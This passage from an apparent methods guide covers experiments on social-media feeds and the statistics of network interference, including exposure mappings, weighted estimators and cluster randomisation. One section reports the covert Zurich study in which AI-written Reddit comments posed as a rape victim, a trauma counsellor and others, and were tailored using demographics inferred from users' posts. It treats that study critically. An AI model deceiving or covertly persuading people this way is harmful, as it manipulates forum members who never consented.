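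About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could estimate the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative views on policies and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
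| Conservative activists' share of followed accounts | 0.18 | −0.01 |

Only the entries of 0.12 and 0.18 differ reliably from zero. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. This experiment comes closest of the three to testing beliefs, and it found an effect on opinions about current events but none on party loyalty.

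Switching the algorithm off may have had so little effect because users kept following the accounts it had led them to. X's algorithm favoured posts by political activists over posts by news organisations, and people who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched it on. The treatment therefore changed the network itself, which is a problem for any method that assumes the network is fixed.

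However, participants had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and they used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues found that the asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently.

### Why Meta's experiments found no political effects

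During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a series of experiments. They gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, or removed political adverts. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes affected polarisation or other political attitudes.

In the chronological-feed experiment, Meta's researchers switched an algorithm off for people who were used to it, and doing the same on X had no detectable effect either. This may explain why opinions didn't change in Meta's experiment, but it can't explain why polarisation didn't, because polarisation on X didn't change whether the algorithm was switched on or off.

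Alternatively, the Meta experiments may have changed too many things at once. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and brings in others, and a like-minded source can post recipes as well as insults. Piccardi and colleagues argue that earlier experiments had mixed results because they made such broad changes, whereas their own experiment targeted the posts most likely to polarise.

The effects may also be too small for most experiments to detect. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 21,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.027 standard deviations. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge needed fewer partly because it compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. Interference from friends whose feeds had not changed could also have shrunk the effects that Meta's experiments measured.

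### AI-written posts in live feeds

None of these experiments tested AI authorship. Language models sorted posts for the two extension experiments, but the researchers only moved or added posts that already existed. Some of those posts were probably AI-written, since anyone can post model output on X, but the experiments didn't compare them with human-written ones.

No published trial appears to have added AI-written posts to people's live feeds and then asked those people what they believed. *The impact of generative AI on social media* (Møller, Romero et al., 2026) tested AI writing tools with 680 Americans, but in a controlled imitation of a platform. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza et al., 2026) used an extension to hide toxic posts from real feeds for six weeks, but studied mental health.

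The missing trial is technically possible, since a browser extension can insert newly generated posts, but it is hard to make those posts work like real ones. A post that exists only in Maya's browser needs believable likes and replies, and she may notice if its share button does nothing. Even if she doesn't, Tom will never receive what she tried to share. If the researchers publish the post from a real account instead, Tom can see it, but so can thousands of people who never agreed to take part.

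### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with almost 4 million members, without telling anyone on the forum. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked.

A model first screened out posts that required knowledge of recent events. The system then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had changed minds on the forum. For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, a language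 model picked one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

The measure of persuasion was the "delta", a symbol that a post's author awards to a comment that changed their view at least partly.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
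| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The large gap between AI and human comments doesn't come from a randomised comparison. Random assignment only decided which kind of AI reply a post received. Human members chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, and their average includes people who wrote only a line or two. The abstract also reports a comparison with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, which partly addresses this problem. The personalised AI replies did better than about 99% of those members. That makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to low-effort human comments, but it still isn't an estimate of the authorship effect.

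In the randomised part of the experiment, personalisation made little difference, as in the survey experiments. Training a model to write like successful members may even have made it less persuasive.

The researchers also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, because the others were later deleted. People who delete a post may differ from people who leave it up, perhaps because they are less willing to admit they were wrong. If deletions were spread evenly across conditions and none of the people who deleted their posts would have awarded a delta, the rate for personalised replies would fall from 18% to about 8%.

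A delta is also given publicly, by someone who asked for counter-arguments. It doesn't show how far their view moved or whether the change lasted a week, and some people may award one out of politeness. Other people who read the thread could also have been persuaded or put off, but nobody asked them. In the congestion charge example, the experiment recorded whether Maya gave the commenter a delta, but not whether other readers changed their views.

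### Why the Zurich results went unpublished

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

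The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but at first declined to block publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks small. Reddit suspended the accounts and considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. After the backlash, the researchers decided not to publish the completed experiment, according to a university statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

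The comments are still available because Reddit let the moderators release an archive. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of them and had people check samples of the results. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, and 46% referred to the identity of the person it was answering or of some other group. Two thirds did at least one of these. About 75% cited outside sources such as studies or laws, 65% appealed to personal experience, and 93% contained some disagreement or correction. Earlier research on the same forum found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority.

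The deltas therefore reflect AI-written text together with, in many cases, an invented life story. A human commenter willing to pose as a trauma counsellor might have earned more deltas too. It isn't possible to work out from the archive how much the false identities contributed, because it doesn't record which comments belonged to which version. Jaidka and Ahmed also didn't test whether comments with a false identity earned more deltas than those without one.

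### Experiments that stay inside the browser

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by keeping what they write off the platform. In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) built an extension that replaces a post and its comments on a real Reddit page, but only in the participant's browser. If the participant votes or replies, the page responds as usual, but the extension stores the action instead of sending it to Reddit. Only people who have signed up see the invented material, and the researchers explain the deception afterwards.

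In a test with 219 people, those who saw altered posts were no more likely to find the page unusual than those who saw genuine ones, even when the researchers had warned them that posts might be fake. The test used two posts from a humour forum and could rule out only differences of half a standard deviation or more. Outer Limits works only on the old desktop version of Reddit, and Mao and colleagues report no results on persuasion yet. But a researcher could use Outer Limits to show one group an AI-written comment and another group a human-written comment of the same length, with the same username and number of votes. That would isolate the effect of authorship better than the Zurich experiment did, and would deceive only people who had volunteered for a study.

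This design can't measure spread because it deliberately prevents it. Platforms with open software may offer a way round this. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point to Bluesky, a social network on which outsiders can build components such as feeds and moderation services. Researchers there could run their own feed rather than modify someone else's, and participants' replies and reshares would reach real people. That would bring back the question of consent for everyone the participants know.

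### From one feed to every feed

The ranking experiments all changed the feeds of a few thousand people scattered across platforms with many millions of users. In the notation used for the congestion charge, they estimate

Y(changed feed; everyone else's as usual) − Y(usual feed; everyone else's as usual)

This is a direct effect, which Stray and colleagues call a first-order effect. They say their design can't estimate the second-order effects of changing the feed for all users. They suggest that six months was long enough to capture "equilibrium effects", meaning that individual users had time to get used to a new feed. Those users' friends and the people who write the posts had almost no reason to adjust, because the experiment affected so few users.

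Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect. People who become less polarised tend to like and share posts that are less polarising, which would improve their friends' feeds. Politicians and journalists who want attention would have a reason to write whatever the new ranking rewards. The platform could also change its phone app, where most people do most of their reading.

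The evidence for the first step is weak, though. In the 2024 experiment on X, people with extra hostile posts in their feeds reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra hostile posts led people to reshare more.

A platform-wide change could also have a smaller effect. Writers may learn to satisfy a ranking system without becoming more constructive, for example by adding a polite opening sentence to an insulting post. Opponents may not notice a campaign that reaches a few hundred people, but they have a reason to answer one that reaches everybody. During the Zurich experiment, no member of the forum voiced a suspicion that the accounts' comments were AI-written, but somebody probably would have if thousands of such accounts had been posting. Once people know that a forum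 is full of AI accounts, they may discount everything they read there, including posts by humans.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let d be the effect of changing one person's own feed, and suppose that each person also moves by a fraction r of the average change among their contacts. In a scattered experiment the contacts hardly change, so researchers measure d. If every feed changes, the average effect b has to satisfy

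b = d + r × b, so b = d / (1 − r)

If d is the 1.5 degrees from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the platform-wide effect is 3 degrees when people move half as far as their contacts do (r = 0.5) and 1 degree when they react against their contacts just as strongly (r = −0.5). The experiment would have produced the same 1.5 degrees in both cases.

To estimate r, researchers would have to change the feeds of people who are connected to one another. Piccardi and colleagues say their method cannot do this, because it requires changing the experience of whole groups of users together. An extension that Maya installs does not change Tom's feed unless he installs it too.

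## How does an exposure mapping turn a network experiment into an estimate?

A browser extension changes one person's feed, but an account that publishes a post changes the feeds of everyone who follows it. Researchers can therefore study connected readers by randomising accounts instead of readers. They might recruit the owners of accounts that discuss the congestion charge, then toss a coin for each account to decide whether it publishes an AI-written post this week.

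The researchers toss coins to determine what the accounts publish, but they want to know what the readers come to believe, and they did not randomize the readers directly. Maya may follow three of the accounts and Tom none. Aronow and Samii provide the standard method for relating the coin tosses to readers' beliefs. It combines the design (the rules for the coin tosses) with an exposure mapping, which converts each set of coin-toss results into an exposure for every reader, and an estimand, which compares readers' beliefs under two exposures.

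### Origins in vaccine research

Epidemiologists could never ignore interference, because vaccinating one person can protect the neighbours. Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, traces the idea of an exposure mapping to a 1995 paper by Halloran and Struchiner. In 2008 Hudgens and Halloran analysed the case where people live in separate groups, such as villages. They assumed that people affect one another only within a group (partial interference) and that only the proportion of treated people in the group matters, not who they are (stratified interference). An experimenter can then compare, for example, groups where 75% of people got the vaccine with groups where 25% did.

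Researchers still use this grouped approach where it fits. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, randomised villages to different doses of a household programme, then households within them. Its analysis assumes that villages do not affect each other, but a household may respond to the share of treated households around it. Methods for networks without such boundaries have spread more slowly in this field, according to *Designs for Vaccine Studies*.

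A social platform doesn't divide into villages, so an experiment on one needs a more general approach. Manski, in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, lets a person's response depend on the full list of everybody's treatments, and considers assumptions under which many lists have the same effect on that person. The strongest assumption is no interference, the weakest allows unrestricted interaction, and interference only within groups lies in between. Aronow and Samii describe their exposure mapping as equivalent to Manski's "effective treatments" function. They added a way to estimate average effects, with a margin of error, from any known lottery and any known mapping.

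### Four readers and two accounts

In an invented example, accounts A and B each independently publish an AI-written post with probability 1/2. Four readers each follow one or both accounts, and a reader counts as exposed if at least one account they follow publishes such a post.

| Reader | Follows | Belief if unexposed | Belief if exposed | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A | 50 | 54 | 1/2 |
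| R2 | B | 50 | 54 | 1/2 |
| R3 | A and B | 60 | 62 | 3/4 |
| R4 | A and B | 60 | 62 | 3/4 |

Real researchers would see only one of the two beliefs for each reader, but they would know the last column, which the method depends on.

Write Z for the result of the lottery. It has four possible values (neither account publishes, only A does, only B does, or both do), each with probability 1/4. Write θᵢ for whatever the researchers know about reader i's place in the network, which here is the list of accounts the reader follows. The exposure mapping f combines the two:

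Dᵢ = f(Z, θᵢ)

Dᵢ is 1 if at least one account on the list publishes an AI-written post, and 0 otherwise. In Aronow and Samii's applications, the people who might receive the treatment are also the people whose outcomes are measured. Here the accounts receive the treatment and the readers report their beliefs, but the steps are the same.

The exposure probability πᵢ(d) is the chance that reader i ends up with exposure d. Researchers calculate it by adding up the probabilities of all the lottery results that would give the reader that exposure. R3 is exposed under three of the four results, so π₃(1) = 3/4 and π₃(0) = 1/4. Researchers can calculate these probabilities from the lottery and the follow lists alone, so they don't need to know how readers behave or think.

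Listing every possible random assignment quickly becomes impractical as an experiment grows. The ten-person example in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) has only 45 possible assignments because exactly two people are treated. If a coin flip decides treatment for each of twenty accounts, there are more than a million. Researchers can instead simulate the random assignment many times and count how often each reader receives each exposure. Rarer exposures need more simulations. If a reader's chance of an exposure is as low as 1 in 2,000, Aronow and Samii's formula requires at least 10,593 simulations to keep the resulting bias below half a percent, which a modern computer can easily run.

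Simulation can't help when a probability is zero. A fifth reader who followed neither account could never be exposed, so researchers couldn't learn from the experiment how exposure affects that reader. They have to leave such people out, so their estimate applies only to readers who could have been either exposed or unexposed.

### The assumption in the mapping

Aronow and Samii's central condition is that the mapping captures all the interference there is. If two lottery results z and z′ give a reader the same exposure, the reader must end up with the same belief under both:

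f(z, θᵢ) = f(z′, θᵢ) implies yᵢ(z) = yᵢ(z′)

In the example, R3 must end at 62 whether A, B or both publish, and nothing B publishes can affect R1. Each reader's four potential outcomes then reduce to two, yᵢ(1) and yᵢ(0). This restores something like the no-interference assumption, except that a reader's belief depends on their own exposure instead of their treatment.

This condition is a strong assumption, and it would fail if R3 told R1 about B's post over lunch, because R1's belief would then depend on B. Sävje points out that experimenters cannot verify the condition. He also separates two purposes that a mapping usually serves at once. Researchers use it to define which part of the treatments interests them, and to assume that nothing else about the treatments affects the outcome. A vaccine study can sensibly define a spillover effect within households without claiming that no infection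 passes between households. How the estimates change when the assumption is false is a separate problem, and in this example the condition holds exactly for all four readers.

The estimand compares the average belief if every reader had exposure d with the average if every reader had exposure d′:

τ(d, d′) = (1/N) × Σ [yᵢ(d) − yᵢ(d′)]

For the four readers, τ(1, 0) = (4 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3. Since each of them follows at least one account, this is also the total effect.

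### Why comparing exposed and unexposed readers fails

Suppose the coins come up so that only A publishes. R1, R3 and R4 are exposed and report beliefs of 54, 62 and 62, which average 59.33. R2 is unexposed and reports 50. The difference is 9.33, more than three times the true effect.

Although the lottery gave every account the same chance of selection, readers had different chances of exposure. R3 and R4 were more likely to be exposed because they follow more accounts, and they also supported the charge more strongly to begin with. A similar imbalance is likely on a real platform, where people who follow many accounts about local politics probably differ from people who follow one.

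A larger experiment wouldn't solve this. With 250 separate copies of the example, for a total of 1,000 readers and 500 accounts, the simple difference would be close to 5.5. That would still be wrong, but its apparent precision would make it more convincing.

Aronow and Samii tested how much this matters in real friendship networks, using survey data from 144 American school classes. They simulated an experiment that treats a tenth of the students, with made-up effects on the number of after-school activities each student joins. In the simulation, the true effect of having a treated friend was about half an activity. The simple comparison overstated this effect by 0.42, and its 95% interval excluded the true value in all 500 runs.

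A regression that adjusts for the number of friends removed nearly all of that bias. But its 95% interval contained the true effect in only 84% of runs, and in 66% to 71% of runs for the two effects that involved being treated oneself. This was partly because the effects differed from student to student, and an ordinary regression doesn't give each student equal weight when it averages them.

### Weighting by the chance of exposure

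The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which comes from a 1952 paper on survey sampling, deals with the uneven chances directly. Each reader who has exposure d counts in inverse proportion to their chance of having it:

estimated mean under d = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ(d), summed over readers whose exposure was d

Yᵢ is the belief reader i actually reports. A reader who had a 1-in-4 chance of the exposure and received it counts four times, to make up for the three times in four when they would have been missing. This weighting is exactly right on average, because reader i contributes yᵢ(d)/πᵢ(d) with probability πᵢ(d) and nothing otherwise, so their expected contribution is yᵢ(d).

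If only A publishes, the exposed readers' sum is 54/(1/2) + 62/(3/4) + 62/(3/4) = 273.33, and dividing by four readers gives 68.33. The unexposed sum is 50/(1/2) = 100, which gives 25. The estimated effect is 43.33. The same calculation for every result of the lottery gives:

| Who publishes | Estimated mean if exposed | Estimated mean if unexposed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 170 | −170 |
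| Only A | 68.33 | 25 | 43.33 |
| Only B | 68.33 | 25 | 43.33 |
| Both | 95.33 | 0 | 95.33 |

The four results are equally likely and the estimated effects average exactly 3, so the estimator is unbiased. But the researchers run the lottery only once, and none of the four estimates is close to 3, so the estimator is useless here. The standard deviation of the estimate is 102 points on a 100-point scale.

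The weights cause this problem. When neither account publishes, the four unexposed readers have weights of 2, 2, 4 and 4, so the formula counts four people as twelve and gives an average belief of 170. Weights can be much more extreme in large networks. In Aronow and Samii's school data, a student with 39 friends had a 0.00067 chance of being treated while having no treated friend. If this happened, the student would count as about 1,500 people.

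### Steadier versions of the estimate

The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of readers:

estimated mean under d = Σ [Yᵢ/πᵢ(d)] ÷ Σ [1/πᵢ(d)], both summed over readers whose exposure was d

When neither account publishes, the unexposed mean becomes 680/12 = 56.67, which is a possible belief and close to the true 55. Dividing introduces a small bias, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased.

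With only four readers, the bias isn't small. If only A publishes, the Hájek estimate is 58.57 − 50 = 8.57, barely better than the simple difference. If both publish or neither does, one of the two groups is empty and there is no estimate. R3 and R4 are unexposed only when neither account publishes, and then nobody is exposed, so no single run allows a comparison between exposed readers and unexposed readers like R3 and R4.

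The 250 copies solve this because the coin flips differ between copies. The table shows how the three methods perform with 1,000 readers when the true effect is 3.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Hájek | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The two weighted estimators usually differ less than this. In a simulation of 400 people by Aronow and colleagues, the effect being estimated was 58.1. The Hájek estimate had a bias of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 36.7, compared with a standard deviation of 45.3 for Horvitz–Thompson. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) also reports wider intervals for Horvitz–Thompson.

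Another remedy is to measure beliefs before the experiment. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate depends on where zero falls on the scale, so it varies widely when all the outcomes are far from zero, as beliefs between 50 and 62 are. Suppose an earlier survey had recorded the four readers at 50, 50, 60 and 60. Applying the estimator to each reader's change since that survey gives 0, 3.33, 3.33 and 5.33 for the four lottery results. These estimates still average 3, and each is now plausible.

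In practice, past beliefs won't predict present ones so perfectly, but even a rough prediction helps. Subtracting 55 from everybody's score would give estimates of −5, 6.67, 6.67 and 3.67. Aronow and Samii show that such adjustments preserve unbiasedness as long as the predictions don't use the experiment's own outcomes. If researchers fit the predictions to those outcomes, the estimates are no longer guaranteed to be exactly unbiased, though the bias normally disappears as the experiment grows.

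### Why the margin of error is an upper bound

To attach a margin of error, researchers need the variance of their estimate, meaning how much it would vary if they could repeat the lottery. For the difference between two estimated means, this is

variance of exposed mean + variance of unexposed mean − 2 × covariance of the two

The covariance causes the difficulty because its formula includes the product of R1's exposed and unexposed beliefs, which nobody can observe together. It also includes products for some pairs of different readers, such as R1's exposed belief and R3's unexposed belief. The design never produces that combination, because A's post reaches both readers. Collecting more data with the same design wouldn't fill these gaps.

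Aronow and Samii avoid this problem with an inequality. For any two numbers a and b, the product ab is never larger than a²/2 + b²/2, and researchers can estimate a² and b² separately because each appears in some runs of the lottery. For R1, this replaces the unobservable product 54 × 50 = 2,700 with 2,708. The excess is always half the squared difference between the two numbers. Each replacement can only raise the estimated variance, so on average the estimate is at least as large as the true variance. Statisticians call such an estimate conservative.

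The size of the overestimate depends on the case. For the four readers, the estimated variance averages 10,439 against a true value of 10,427. The gap was larger in the simulation on school networks. For the two effects that involved being treated, the estimated standard errors were about twice what they should have been, and the 95% Horvitz–Thompson intervals contained the true value in up to 99% of runs. A researcher using these intervals might miss a real effect but is less likely to report a false one.

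The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is reliable in large samples only if each reader's exposure is tied to the exposures of a limited number of others, a further requirement that platforms may well violate. Aronow and Samii note that this fails if one person's treatment can change everybody's exposure. An account with a million followers comes close to that, because one coin toss settles a million exposures at once. For measuring uncertainty, those million readers count as little more than one observation.

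### An experiment in 56 schools

Aronow and Samii applied the method to an anti-conflict programme in American middle schools, run with the psychologist Elizabeth Paluck and her colleague Hana Shepherd. The researchers first asked students to name up to ten schoolmates they had chosen to spend time with in the previous two weeks, in person or online. They treated two students as friends if either had named the other.

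The lottery had two stages. The researchers randomly chose 28 of the 56 schools to host the programme. Each school had a list of 40 to 64 eligible students, and in the host schools the researchers randomly picked half of those students to take part. Participants met programme staff every two weeks to discuss conflicts at their school and work out ways to help. At the end of the year, students reported whether they had worn a wristband that the programme gave out as a public sign of support.

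The mapping sorts students into five exposures according to whether their school hosted the programme, whether they took part, and whether at least one friend did. The table uses Hájek estimates to compare four of these exposures with the fifth, attending a school without the programme, where essentially nobody wore the wristband. The Horvitz–Thompson estimates differ from these by less than 1.5 percentage points.

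| Exposure | Increase in chance of wearing the wristband | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Host school only | 6 points | −7 to 18 |
| Friend took part, student did not | 15 points | 8 to 23 |
| Student took part, no friend did | 29 points | 5 to 53 |
| Student and friend both took part | 31 points | 21 to 40 |

Having a participating friend was about half as effective as taking part. An analyst who used data only from the host schools and compared participants with non-participants who had a participating friend would have found an effect of around 15 points, about half the full effect. Aronow and Samii also see the spillover as useful in practice, because a school can change its norms without putting every student through the programme.

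The estimate for students who took part without a participating friend has a very wide interval, presumably because there were few of them. We therefore can't tell whether a friend's participation adds anything for students who already take part themselves. The table's estimates also cover only the 2,050 eligible students who had some chance of every exposure. They exclude other students, who could have a participating friend but could never be chosen to take part.

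Wearing a wristband is a behaviour, so it may not reflect a change of belief. Aronow and Samii call their exposures "reduced form", meaning that the estimates combine the effects of every channel from one student to another without separating them. An experiment on AI-written posts that used this method would have the same limitation.

### Which mapping suits AI-written posts?

The method doesn't specify a mapping, so researchers have to choose one, and their choice amounts to a theory of how beliefs form. Suppose Maya follows 10 accounts, all of them in the lottery, and 2 publish an AI-written post. Tom follows 100, and 5 of them do. The table shows how six mappings would describe their exposure (the figures in the last three rows depend on further invented details).

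| Mapping | Maya | Tom | What it claims about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Yes | Yes | One post has the full effect, and more add nothing |
| Count | 2 | 5 | The number of sources matters, but not which ones they are |
| Share | 20% | 5% | Posts matter in proportion to everything else a person follows |
| Count weighted by tie | 2 | 0.5 | Close friends persuade more than strangers |
| Count weighted by impressions | 3 | 10 | An account matters as much as the reader tends to see of it |
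| Two-step reach | 12 | 60 | Arguments also arrive through people who pass them on |

Maya is more exposed than Tom by two of these measures and less exposed by three. The "any" mapping fits if hearing an argument once has the full effect, while a count allows effects to build up. With a count, researchers can estimate a separate average belief for each number of posts, so they don't have to assume that every extra post has the same effect.

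Because Maya follows a fixed number of accounts, "two posts" and "20%" describe exactly the same lottery results for her, so the count and share mappings make the same assumption about her. The mappings differ in which people they group together. Comparing 20% with zero groups Maya's 2 posts with Tom's 20, whereas comparing two posts with none groups her 2 with his 2. Researchers who can't decide between the mappings can record both the number of treated contacts and the total number of contacts, as in an example in Bhadra and Schweinberger's review, but they then have many more exposures to estimate.

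Weights make the mapping more realistic if researchers can get them right. The Facebook turnout study counted only close friends, in effect giving them a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero. For AI-written posts, closeness isn't obviously the right weight, because a campaign may rely on accounts that pose as experts or neighbours but aren't friends with anyone.

Weighting by impressions (recorded displays of a post on a user's screen) comes closest to what people encounter, but the weights have to be fixed before the lottery. Researchers could use the number of times each account's posts appeared on Maya's screen in the month before the lottery. If they used impressions from the experiment itself, her exposure would depend partly on how long she scrolled and what the ranking system showed her. They could then no longer calculate πᵢ(d) from the coins, and people who saw more posts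 might differ from people who saw fewer in the ways the lottery was supposed to balance.

Two-step reach is the only one of the six that includes accounts Maya doesn't follow. It counts publishing accounts followed by Maya or by anyone she follows, so it allows for Tom reading a post and repeating its argument to her. But it can make the estimate less precise when only direct contacts matter. When Aronow and colleagues simulated such a network, switching from a one-step to a two-step mapping raised the standard deviation of the estimate from 36.7 to 44.1, because the finer mapping splits people into more exposures and leaves fewer of them in each.

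Every detailed mapping is limited in the same way, because it divides people among more exposure levels. With 10 accounts, Maya has 2 possible exposures under "any", 11 under a count, and 1,024 if every combination of accounts is a different exposure. Bhadra and Schweinberger warn that the estimators need enough people at each level, and that when there are many levels, some may have too few.

Even the simplest mapping can leave some people with almost no chance of being unexposed. Suppose the researchers toss a separate fair coin for each account to decide whether it publishes an AI-written post. The chance that none of Maya's ten accounts publishes one is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that none of Tom's hundred does is less than 1 in 10³⁰. Tom's chance is above zero, but no experiment will ever observe him unexposed unless the researchers change the randomization, for instance by tossing one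 coin for a whole group of accounts.

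## How can an experiment give enough people each level of exposure?

Suppose a study recruits 10,000 readers like Maya, who each follow ten accounts, and tosses a fair coin to decide whether each account publishes an AI-written post. Each reader has a 1 in 1,024 chance of following no accounts that publish one, so about ten readers will be completely unexposed. About ten more will follow only accounts that publish one, and roughly two thirds of readers will follow four, five or six such accounts. Only about twenty readers will therefore have exposure that resembles what they would see if all accounts or none were treated.

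Recruiting more people hardly helps. If the readers followed twenty accounts instead of ten, the study would need 1,024 times as many readers to find the same ten unexposed ones. In *Graph Cluster Randomization*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) proved that when each user is assigned by a separate coin toss, the variance of the weighted estimate can grow exponentially with the number of contacts. They proposed tossing one coin for each cluster of connected users instead.

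### One coin for a whole cluster

In graph-cluster randomisation, researchers divide the network into clusters of closely connected users and toss one coin for each cluster, so everyone in a cluster gets the same treatment. If Maya's ten contacts belong to two clusters, the chance that none of them publishes an AI-written post rises to 1 in 4. If Tom's hundred contacts belong to six clusters, the chance for him rises from less than 1 in 10³⁰ to 1 in 64. The chance now depends on the number of clusters a reader's contacts belong to, not the number of contacts.

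One way to form clusters is to pick a user as a centre, set aside everyone within two steps of that user, and repeat with those left until nobody remains. Every user who isn't a centre then joins the nearest one. This keeps the centres apart, so any one person and their contacts fall into only a few clusters. Ugander and colleagues proved that in networks where the number of people around a user doesn't grow too fast with each further step, these clusters make the variance grow only in proportion to the number of contacts.

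Clusters can be too large. Ugander and colleagues calculated the variance of the estimated effect for people arranged in a ring, each influenced by the neighbour on either side. Clusters of three, the size of a person's neighbourhood (the person and their two neighbours), cut the variance by about a third compared with flipping a coin for each person. With clusters of ten, nearly all of that reduction disappears, because the experiment has far fewer coin flips.

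Clustering also helps researchers who make a simple comparison of treated and untreated users. In the version of the congestion-charge example where every source adds to the effect, readers gain 4 points from their own feeds and up to 6 from their contacts, so the total effect is 10. If each reader is assigned by a separate coin flip, the difference between treated and untreated readers is 4 points. In a clustered experiment, the difference is 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4 if 40% of each reader's contacts are in the reader's own cluster, and 9.4 if 90% are.

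Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) proved in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* that if influences add up and none is negative, clustering never makes the bias worse, even when the clusters are badly chosen. The guarantee fails if some people react against the treatment of others. Suppose a reader gains 4 points from their own feed, gains 2 from contacts inside the cluster and loses 2 because of what people outside it are reading. The total effect is 4. Randomizing each person separately would estimate this correctly, but randomizing by cluster would give an estimate of 6.

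### Counting most contacts as all contacts

Researchers can also relax the definition of exposure. A user has what Ugander and colleagues call full neighbourhood exposure when the user and all of their contacts receive the treatment. An absolute threshold requires only a certain number of treated contacts, such as five, and a fractional threshold requires a certain share, such as 70%. A stricter threshold also requires those contacts to have enough treated contacts of their own.

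Exposure is much more common when it requires a threshold number of treated contacts instead of all of them. If a separate fair coin flip decides whether each person is treated, the chance that a user and all ten contacts are treated is 1 in 2,048, or about 0.0005. The chance that the user and at least seven of the contacts are treated is 0.086.

The 70% threshold introduces bias because researchers count a person with seven treated contacts out of ten as if all ten were treated. Among people who pass the threshold, the average share of treated contacts is 74%, and in the matching control group it is 26%. If every source adds to the effect, comparing these groups gives 4 + 0.48 × 6, or about 6.9 points, which is closer than 4 to the full effect of 10 but still well below it.

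A threshold also discards everyone between the two groups. *Using Exposure Mappings as Side Information in Experiments with Interference* (Choi, 2018) illustrates this with an imaginary row of nine schools, some of which receive deworming treatment. One treated school stands between two untreated ones and has about as many infections as they do, because children reinfect one another. Leaving out such schools gives a better idea of what treating every school would achieve, but leaves only four treated schools.

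In simulations of 1,000-person networks, Eckles and colleagues found that clustering usually worked better. When groups were tightly knit and friends influenced each other fairly strongly, clustering lowered the typical error by about 40%. Assigning each person by a separate coin toss and then applying a 75% threshold also reduced the bias, but it left so few people to analyze that the typical error sometimes rose by almost 400%.

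### Treating different shares of different clusters

If everyone in a cluster gets the same treatment, researchers can't easily separate the effect of people's own feeds from the effect of their friends' feeds. A two-stage saturation design separates them by using two lotteries. The first gives each cluster a saturation, the share of its members who will be treated, and the second picks those members. The vaccine trials that compare groups with 75% and 25% coverage follow the same logic. Comparing treated and untreated people in the same cluster gives a direct effect, while comparing untreated people across clusters with different saturations gives a spillover effect.

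Eckles and colleagues describe a simple version called hole punching. Researchers toss a coin to assign each cluster to treatment or control, then independently switch each member's assignment with a small probability. If that probability is 0.18, about 82% of people in a treatment cluster are treated, and about 18% in a control cluster. The table shows the chances for a user whose ten contacts are all in their cluster.

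| Design | User and all ten contacts treated | User treated, at least seven contacts treated | User untreated, at least seven contacts treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coins | 0.0005 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| One coin per cluster | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One coin per cluster, 18% flipped | 0.056 | 0.37 | 0.082 |

The 0.056 is half of 0.82^11, plus a negligible chance that all eleven members of a control cluster are flipped. It is more than a hundred times the chance with separate coins. Flipping reduces the chance from the 0.5 that pure clustering would give, but it produces the untreated people surrounded by treated friends in the last column.

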